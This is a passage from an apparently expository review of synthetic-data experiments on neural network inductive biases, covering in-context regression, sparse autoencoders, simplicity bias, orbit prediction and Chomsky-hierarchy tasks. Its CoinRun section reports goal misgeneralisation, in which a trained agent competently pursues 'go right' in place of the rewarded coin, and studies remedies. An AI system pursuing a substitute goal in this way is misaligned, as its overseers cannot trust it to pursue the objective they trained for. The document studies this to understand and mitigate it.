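Because the generator was known, Garg and colleagues could also check for memorisation. The transformer had trained on 32 million weight vectors, and predicting with the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. They also trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, where the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, and the transformer did about as well as before.

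*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) then varied the number of functions in the training data. Each function had eight weights and noisy outputs, and two exact predictors served as references. One averages the training functions, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt, and is optimal if the function comes from the training list. The other is ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted weights towards zero and is optimal for new functions drawn from the full distribution.

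With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched the list-based predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of functions grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. More training examples per function brought the transformer closer to the list-based predictor below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

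Above the threshold, the transformer had a higher loss on its own training functions than the best possible predictor. This was a failure if judged by excess loss alone, but departing from the optimum let the transformer solve new functions. To check whether it had trained too briefly, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold did not move.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) built on these two studies in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* and reproduced the shift from one predictor to the other. With 32 training functions, they also found that the transformer first approached the general solution and later moved towards the list-based one. A researcher who stopped training early would therefore have drawn a different conclusion about which rule the transformer tends to learn.

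They also show why matching predictions can mislead. Suppose a prompt contains one example, with input (1, 1) and output 1. Under one set of prior assumptions, all weight pairs that add up to about 1 are plausible, and they form a single cluster around (0.5, 0.5). Another set favours weights near zero, so the plausible pairs form two clusters, near (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average weights are the same in both cases, so the average prediction for the input (1, −1) is 0 in both, and comparing average predictions cannot distinguish them.

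Aswadi and colleagues therefore let the transformer continue a prompt many times and estimated the hidden parameters from each completed sequence. For a coin that landed heads in 5 of 32 flips, the spread of the estimates closely matched the exact answer. For regression on functions outside the training list, the spread matched neither reference. The researchers could not tell whether the transformer really differed from both references or whether their method's assumptions had failed.

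### Using several references to find what a model missed

A second reference can show what kind of error a model makes. In one of Feder and Urbanke's generators, each of 16 labels stands for a pair. The first part of the pair has two possible values and the second has eight. The two parts change independently, but the mapping from labels to pairs is hidden and differs from sequence to sequence. A predictor that infers the pairs has 58 free transition probabilities to estimate, while one that treats the labels as unrelated has 240. The table gives each predictor's loss after 1,024 labels, minus the loss of a predictor given all the hidden parameters. Each transformer entry gives the results of two runs.

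| Predictor | Excess loss (bits per label) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, allows for pairs | 0.0378 |
| Bayesian, ignores pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.1335 and 0.1430 |
| Eight-layer transformer, more training | 0.0397 and 0.0402 |

An excess of 0.14 bits means little by itself, but it is close to the value in the second row, which suggests that the two-layer transformers learned the individual transitions fairly well and missed the pairs. The eight-layer transformers came close to the optimum, which is hard to do without using the pairs.

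Researchers can also use a reference to predict how badly a model should do when the data change. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 labels with a fixed table of pairs, then shuffled the labels. A Bayesian predictor that keeps using the old table never recovers, however long the sequence. In the harder of two settings, they calculated that this predictor would have a permanent excess of 2.237 bits. On the test sequences, its excess was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. Nearly all of the transformer's excess came from an assumption that was correct for the training data, so better training on the same data would not have removed it.

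### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Sometimes the aim is to recover hidden structure rather than to predict. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting language models, describe a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers plant known features in artificial activations and check how many the autoencoder recovers.

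In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them.

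TopK uses exactly 20 directions for every example, while BatchTopK uses an average of 20 per example over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to this stricter rule, which they call a stronger inductive bias. But the stricter rule doesn't describe the generator any better, because the true number of active features varies from example to example, typically by four or five.

TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information and that 3,200 directions sufficed. BatchTopK could have stored the same directions, so either its training got stuck or its training objective favours other directions. To find out which, researchers could start a BatchTopK autoencoder from TopK's solution. If it stayed there with a lower loss than ordinary training had reached, ordinary training had got stuck. If it moved away while its loss fell, the objective would be the cause.

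In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, although every type explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The rarest features appear about three times in a million examples, so a shortage of data may explain some of the misses. Korznikov and colleagues blame the reconstruction objective, which improves most when the common features are right.

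*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes them behave more like concepts. Many form trees, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and other features tend to occur together. The benchmark scores each learned direction as a detector of its closest planted feature, using F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations.

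The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 is still not an excess loss, because the classifiers had labels and the autoencoders did not. The autoencoders were also restricted to 4,096 directions to mimic real use. Researchers can know the true features without knowing how many of them an unsupervised method could recover at best. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for neural networks trained to classify. If a network has fewer neurons than there are effective hidden variables, recovery generally fails. With enough neurons, the best solution determines the variables, but only up to a linear transformation, so a single neuron may still mix several of them.

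Another type of autoencoder, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. Matching Pursuit used the overlaps to improve its reconstruction, while its recovery of the features got worse. A researcher without the planted features to check against would have taken the better reconstruction for progress.

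Planted features can test evaluation scores as well as models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a perfect autoencoder from 4,096 true directions and their exact activations. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on a widely used measure of how well researchers can remove an unwanted association by deleting learned features. Another score, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

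### Looking for the cause with seeds and budgets

Excess loss measures the size of a failure but does not identify its cause. The model may have had too little data or too little capacity, its training may have ended in a poor solution, or its inductive bias may favour a different rule. Researchers usually try to separate these causes by increasing the amount of data, capacity or training one at a time, and by repeating each run with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

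For the 64 labels with a fixed table, Feder and Urbanke trained two-layer and four-layer transformers on the same number of sequences. The largest gap to the optimum fell from 0.124 bits with two layers to 0.044 and 0.049 bits in two runs with four layers, which suggests that capacity limited the smaller model. For the hidden table, the eight-layer transformers also had more training and a different schedule, so it is unclear whether they succeeded because of their size or their training.

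When a generator produces new examples at every step, longer training also means more data, so the effects of data and training time are especially hard to separate. Raventós and colleagues compared doubling the number of steps with doubling the number of examples per step. The effects were very similar, which suggests that the total number of examples mattered more than the number of updates.

Training the same model with several random seeds can expose failed optimisation. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language models trained on real text differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine runs with the same settings produced a usable model, and the four failures had different internal faults.

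An average over seeds can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that small transformers trained on addition with reversed digits tend either to succeed or to fail on longer numbers, with few results in between. As the models grow, the chance of success rises gradually, but the most common result jumps. Reporting the share of successful runs and their scores separately is therefore more informative than reporting an average. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs will all fail about 34% of the time, and ten runs will all fail about 3% of the time. One successful run shows that the architecture can learn the task with those settings, a possibility that no number of failed runs can rule out.

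Random seeds also matter when models' scores are close. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder on activations from a real language model, with three seeds each. On several scores, a different variant came out best for each seed.

Mathematical proofs can rule out some explanations for a model's failure. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a simplified transformer that computes the exact least squares solution for a simple regression task. If a trained transformer of that design failed on the task, limited expressive power would not explain the failure. But the proof does not show that training would find the right weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares seven theories with experiments on tasks such as binary addition. Transformers fail to learn many tasks that some of the theories predict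 are easy because a transformer can represent the solution. The failures come from limits on what transformers can express, problems with learning, and biases from the way they encode positions.

Even results that are consistent over many seeds may be inconclusive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, 2025) trained several architectures on tasks with exact Bayesian answers. In the first task, each sequence gradually reveals a random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. When four outputs remain, each has a probability of 1/4, so the correct uncertainty is 2 bits. The second task requires tracking a hidden state that changes over time, and the third requires looking up a stored item. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference in bits between the model's uncertainty and the correct uncertainty.

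| Architecture | Pairing (error) | Hidden state (error) | Look-up (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP (no attention or recurrence) | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

The LSTM's error on the hidden-state task varied by only 0.003 bits over five seeds, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the gaps between architectures are real. The small spread makes an unlucky seed an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out unsuitable training settings. All the architectures shared the same settings on each task, and an architecture trained with settings that don't suit it would do badly on every seed.

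A transformer's error can depend heavily on its set-up. Agarwal and colleagues trained another transformer of about the same size, with a design chosen for the hidden-state task, and its error was 0.000075 bits, about 650 times lower than the 0.049 in the table. That difference is far larger than the one between the transformer and Mamba. An LSTM tuned for the task might also improve, so the table alone is not enough to establish what the LSTM architecture cannot learn.

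The four causes also overlap. Because training settings are part of the inductive bias, a run that regularly ends in a poor solution is both failed optimisation and unsuitable bias. A larger model may have a different bias as well as more capacity. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, when the small transformer was made deeper or wider, it needed more training functions before it moved towards ridge regression. An unsuitable bias can look like a shortage of data if enough examples eventually overcome it. In the earlier three-point example, more of the same data would never overcome the bias.

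## Training data that fit two rules, and which rule the model picks

Suppose a network trains on four strings of letters and must give one letter for each.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aaaaaaaaa | a |
| aaaabaaaa | b |
| bbbbbbbbb | b |
| bbbbabbbb | a |

All four examples fit both "give the middle letter" and "give the fifth letter". The rules disagree on strings of other lengths. In aabaa, the middle letter is b and the fifth is a, so the network's answer shows which rule it follows. Kharitonov and Chaabouni designed this task in 2021 to compare the inductive biases of different architectures.

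Other experiments of this kind also start with two rules and training data on which the rules agree. Researchers then test the trained model on cases where the rules disagree because, as in the earlier three-point example, a held-out score can't show which rule the model learned. Both answers to these cases are consistent with the training data, so the model's choices measure a preference rather than an ability. This interpretation assumes that the model could have learned either rule, so careful studies also train it on data that fit only one of them.

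### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used this design to study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Each example in their main datasets is a list of 50 numbers. One is a linear feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, whose values fall into bands that alternate between the two classes. With five bands, separating the classes takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 features determines the label.

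Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. The linear feature needs one piece, and a slab with five bands needs four. They also rotate the data randomly before training so that no feature corresponds to a single input coordinate.

To find out which features a trained network uses, researchers can randomise some of them. In every test example, they replace a feature's value with one drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the label. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer predicts the class. Performance should fall to chance if the network relies on the feature and stay the same if the network ignores it.

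When Shah and colleagues randomised the linear feature, the networks' score for ranking positive examples above negative ones fell to 0.5, which is chance. When they randomised all the slabs at once instead, the score stayed at a perfect 1.0 and the networks' confidence in their answers barely changed. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network did so on data with one linear feature and 249 slabs.

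The networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slab rule, and the training procedure could find it. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. The networks probably ignored the slabs when the easier linear feature was present because that feature alone can bring the training loss close to zero, which leaves little error to push the weights towards anything else.

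Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear input, one slab input with three bands, and many noise inputs. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear input are larger than those on the slab input by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

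Relying on one feature makes a network fragile. The trained networks changed their answers after a small shift in the linear feature, whereas a classifier that used every feature would change its answer only if someone altered many features at once. When the researchers searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most examples, 99.6% of that change was in the linear feature.

The same thing happened with images. Each image in one dataset joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digits and ignored the photographs, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

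*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this. It ranks the features inside networks trained on the same task and finds that the top-ranked ones generally respond to the photographs. Both results can be right, because randomising the photograph tests whether it affects the answer, and a network may encode the vehicle without using it to answer.

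### When a complex rule becomes worth learning

Shah and colleagues also tested a case where, unlike in the experiments above, relying on the simple feature reduced accuracy. For 10% of the examples, the linear feature took a value between −0.1 and 0.1 that was unrelated to the label, so a network that used only this feature could get about 95% right at most. The slabs, now with seven bands, still determined every label. The networks scored 94–95% on new examples and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the linear feature. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100%.

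The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98–100%, more than the linear feature can explain. They must have fitted most of the remaining training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed examples made them use the slabs in any of the researchers' datasets. Shah and colleagues do not rule out that some other change to the training could work.

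Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a learner should give up a simple rule. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, you could send a rule and then the corrections it needs. The expected cost in bits, leaving out randomness that no rule can predict, is

cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cause. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per label, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The better rule costs 900 bits more at the start and saves 0.15 bits per label, so it wins once there are more than 6,000 examples.

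More data can also make a learner less robust. Suppose a third rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes none on the examples, but depends on quirks of the places where the data came from. Above 180,000 examples, the learner picks this rule, which may fail on data from other places. The robust rule needs the fewest bits in total only between 6,000 and 180,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all helped to predict the label. As the data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

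The theory explains why the networks did not use the slabs, even though the slabs also fit the data. The linear feature already had D = 0, so no amount of data could justify a longer rule. In the noisy version, a predictor using the linear feature has to guess on 10% of the examples, and each guess adds one bit, so D = 0.1. An ideal compressor would switch to a slab once the number of examples exceeded ten times the extra length of the slab rule in bits. Repeating the experiment with increasingly large datasets would show whether the networks switch too.

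Real training might not match the theory, which describes an ideal learner, because it can stop short of that ideal. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on parity, where the label says whether the number of ones among a hidden half of the input bits is odd or even. There are 252 possible halves with 10 bits and 184,756 with 20. For a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its final accuracy, because it learned more slowly. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the data.

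Paren also found that transformers did better than multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, with noisy labels but worse with complex features. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularisation, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

### Surface features and grammar

Which rule a network picks can also depend on its earlier training. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, to test whether a model trained on a lot of text will sort sentences by their grammar when a superficial clue works just as well.

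The models learned to sort sentences generated from templates into two classes. In one task, the main verb of every positive sentence ends in "-ing", and the sentence contains the word "the". Negative sentences have neither property. Each test sentence has only one of the two properties, so the model's answers show which it uses. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length or capital letters, gives 20 such tasks. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

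The test sentences also came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template. Warstadt and colleagues used nine control tasks to check whether each model could learn each feature in isolation, and excluded the combinations that failed.

The study tested 12 new models, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the public RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion. Most models passed most controls, even after little pretraining. But only the public model showed a consistent preference for grammar, and it still relied on the surface clue much of the time.

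To measure how strongly the model preferred the surface rule, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The table shows roughly when the model began to favor the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of unambiguous sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | transition incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | 0.3–1% |
| 100 million | 0.3–1% |
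| 1 billion | 0.1–0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already in transition at 0% |

The models with little pretraining could already recognise most of the grammatical features, but they needed far more text before they tended to use them when something easier was available.

The last row comes from a single model, whose training data also included news and other web text that the other models' data did not. This extra text and differences in model size may partly explain its stronger preference for grammar. But the preference also strengthened as the training data grew from 1 million to 1 billion words, with text from the same two kinds of source.

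The type of surface clue also mattered. Most models chose grammar over sentence length even when every training sentence was ambiguous, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. A claim that a model "prefers surface features" therefore depends on which surface features the researchers chose.

The public model often relied on the form of the main verb rather than the presence of the word "the" when both fit the labels perfectly. Pretraining may have made the grammatical feature just as easy to use, even though the presence of one word seems much simpler. This is consistent with the compression theory, because the length of a rule depends on what the learner already knows.

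### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns by trial and error can face the same ambiguity about what its reward is for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

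The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in the new setting but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

An agent that runs right will pick up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, 59% might look like partial success at finding coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-percentage-point difference may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their levels,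 the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it.

Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agent could have learned "head for the wall", because the coin had always lain next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the agent that chooses actions.

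Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability. They compare how likely the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following simple fixed reactions. In a small grid world, paths that headed efficiently for the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

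In one maze, the training reward was always a yellow diagonal line, so the agent could learn to seek either the colour or the shape. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It generalised by colour rather than shape, but nothing in the training data made that choice wrong.

The most direct remedy is to add training data that separates the two rules. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the coin experiment separately, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze with cheese as the reward in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location. No fixed amount of variety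 therefore guarantees that an agent learns the right goal.

If only a few levels distinguish the goals, training can use those levels more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) favours levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on those levels more often. In a similar cheese maze, every version of the method trained agents to pursue the right goal when 1% of the available levels distinguished the goals, and some versions worked with fewer.

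This method needs at least a few such levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without them. Their agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward, and their algorithm then proposed two possible goals. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained further on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both goals equally without a person's help. The algorithm belongs to a company that employs some of the researchers, which makes the result harder for others to check.

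### Does a good predictor know the rule behind its data?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, apply the idea to models that already predict well. Such a model might have learned the process behind its data, or only patterns that happen to give the right predictions. To find out which, they use an inductive bias probe, in which they give the model many small new tasks and see how it generalises.

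Suppose a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both take it to position 2. A model that has only read lists of moves may or may not treat these two lists as equivalent. The probe has three steps:

1. Assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each position, and train the model briefly on 100 labelled lists of moves.
2. Record its predictions for other lists.
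3. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

If the model keeps track of position, it should give the same label to lists that end in the same place, whatever the labels happen to be. Lists that end in different places should often get different labels. Writing m(x) for the model's prediction and φ(x) for the true state, which here is the position, the two measures are

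same-state agreement = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

different-state separation = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Both scores are necessary, because a model that gave every list the same label would have perfect agreement but no separation. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

They ran the probe on this line of positions, which they call a lattice, and on the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board. The models had learned to predict the next move, and their top prediction was always legal on the five-position lattice and legal more than 99% of the time in Othello. The last row of the table shows a transformer that had no training before the small tasks.

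| Model | Lattice agreement | Lattice separation | Othello agreement | Othello separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The models did well on lattices with few positions and worse as the number grew, and the transformer consistently did worst. Learning to predict Othello moves barely changed the transformer's agreement and lowered its separation.

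The models seem to have learned which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a model can predict those moves without telling the boards apart. The transformer's separation was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. All the models showed this pattern. When the researchers trained models to draw the board, the boards they drew often contained errors but still implied the right set of legal moves.

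It's less clear that the probe predicts how useful a model will be. Vafa and colleagues also trained the models on three new Othello tasks, such as judging which colour has more pieces. They report that models with better probe scores did better on these tasks, based on correlations between accuracy and a ratio that combines the probe's two scores. But they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, but the correlations stay negative without it. Training the transformer to predict Othello moves also raised its accuracy at judging which colour has more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%, without improving its probe scores.

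### An orbit model with the wrong law of gravity

The probe's best-known application is to planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler described as ellipses and Isaac Newton later explained by gravity. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn the force of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

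They then gave it small new tasks based on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. They also trained it on 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

To summarise the force predictions as a law, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

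F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the transformer on forces from many more solar systems and ran the search on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas, none of them close to the true law. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which leaves out distance entirely. A much simpler predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave forces from which the search recovered Newton's law on all five samples. The task was therefore possible with the right information.

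The strange formulas probably don't describe anything the transformer computes. The one above stays between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass, so it is little more than a constant. This suggests that no short formula fitted the predictions well.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times. They had to predict the force at the other 440, and mostly did so badly. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models also had to infer what they were predicting.

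Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, so the model had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so it couldn't measure distance reliably enough to use a law that depends on distance.

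Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues also found that it worked less well when the training set was large, because small errors built up as the model extended an orbit. Adding noise to the training inputs fixed this, and ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than bins.

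The transformer still didn't learn Newton's force until its input was also limited to the recent past. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Positions the transformer can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

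A transformer given 100 of a planet's positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse and continuing it, as Kepler might have done. If it is given only two, it has to compute how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force. In Newton's physics, two successive positions are enough to predict the next one if the time between them is short. The transformer given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting a model by its accuracy would have favored the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

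This addresses only part of the original finding. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet per system and the same gravitational strength throughout, so their transformer never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also looked for the force inside the network but did not run the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a network can contain a quantity without using it on new tasks, much as Warstadt and colleagues' models could recognise grammar without relying on it. Running the probe on the transformer that is given two positions would show whether it uses the force it encodes.

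### The preference depends on the choices offered

The four strings at the start of this section also fit a third rule, which is to give the rarest letter in the string. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested only strings with the same number of letters on either side of the middle, such as aabaa, where the middle letter is also the rarest. They concluded that transformers favour the middle letter and took this as evidence of a bias towards nested structure.

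*Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Wilson and Frank, 2023) added strings such as abaaa, whose middle and fifth letters are both a but whose rarest letter is b. Of 100 transformers trained from different random starting points, 79 gave the rarest letter on every test string, and none consistently gave the middle one. Of 100 convolutional networks, 84 always gave the fifth letter. Wilson and Frank then trained 100 transformers on 40 strings of varying lengths, which ruled out the fifth-letter rule, and all 100 gave the rarest letter. The original experiment had measured a real regularity in the transformers' answers, but the rule used to explain it was wrong.

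An experiment of this kind can only distinguish between rules that give different results on its test cases. In the coin experiment, too, the researchers could not tell "go right" from "go to the wall" until they made the wall passable.

The word "simple" raises a similar problem. Paren lists several definitions from earlier studies. A feature may count as simple if a boundary with few linear pieces can separate the classes using it, if it varies slowly, if a small model can learn it, or if it has a short description. Some researchers call a feature simple if a linear formula can recover it from an untrained network. If "simple" meant whatever networks learn first, simplicity bias would be true by definition. Shah and colleagues avoid this by counting linear pieces before training, but their result then concerns simplicity in that sense.

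*Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks instead favour patterns that occur often in their training data, and that the most common patterns may happen to be simple. Shah and colleagues' data do not fully rule this out. Every example contains every feature, but a single cut on the linear feature covers all the examples in a class, while each band of a slab covers only some of them.

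Paren expects the different definitions to agree in most cases, except on carefully constructed functions, which a generator can produce. One rule could be a linear boundary with 50 arbitrary weights, which has one linear piece but takes many bits to describe. The other could split a single input into 100 equal bands, which requires 99 cuts but takes only a few words to describe. Training networks on data that fit both rules would show whether the number of linear pieces or the description length better predicts what they learn.

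## Raising complexity for architectures trained from scratch

Training different architectures from scratch on the same synthetic tasks shows how much complexity each one can handle. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) did this with 20,910 models and 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

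### Tasks in order of the memory they need

The Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky described in 1956, sorts sets of strings by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Some 0s followed by some 1s |
| Context-free | States and a stack | Palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | States and a tape of limited length | Any word written twice |
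| Recursively enumerable | States and an endless tape | Descriptions of programs that eventually stop |

A machine with two states can tell whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s, since it only has to remember "odd" or "even". Reversing a string takes more memory, because the machine has to remember every symbol. A stack is enough for this, because the machine can put each symbol on top as it reads, then take them off in reverse order. A stack is not enough to repeat a string in its original order, because the first symbol is at the bottom. The machine needs a tape on which it can move back and forth.

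Delétang and colleagues classified each task by the simplest machine that can solve it. They compared a plain recurrent network (RNN) with RNNs that could also learn to use a stack or a tape, and with an LSTM and a transformer. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each architecture got right on selected tasks, averaged over the unseen lengths, for the best run across 10 seeds and several other settings. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% for Bucket Sort.

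| Task | Level | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Even Pairs | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
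| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

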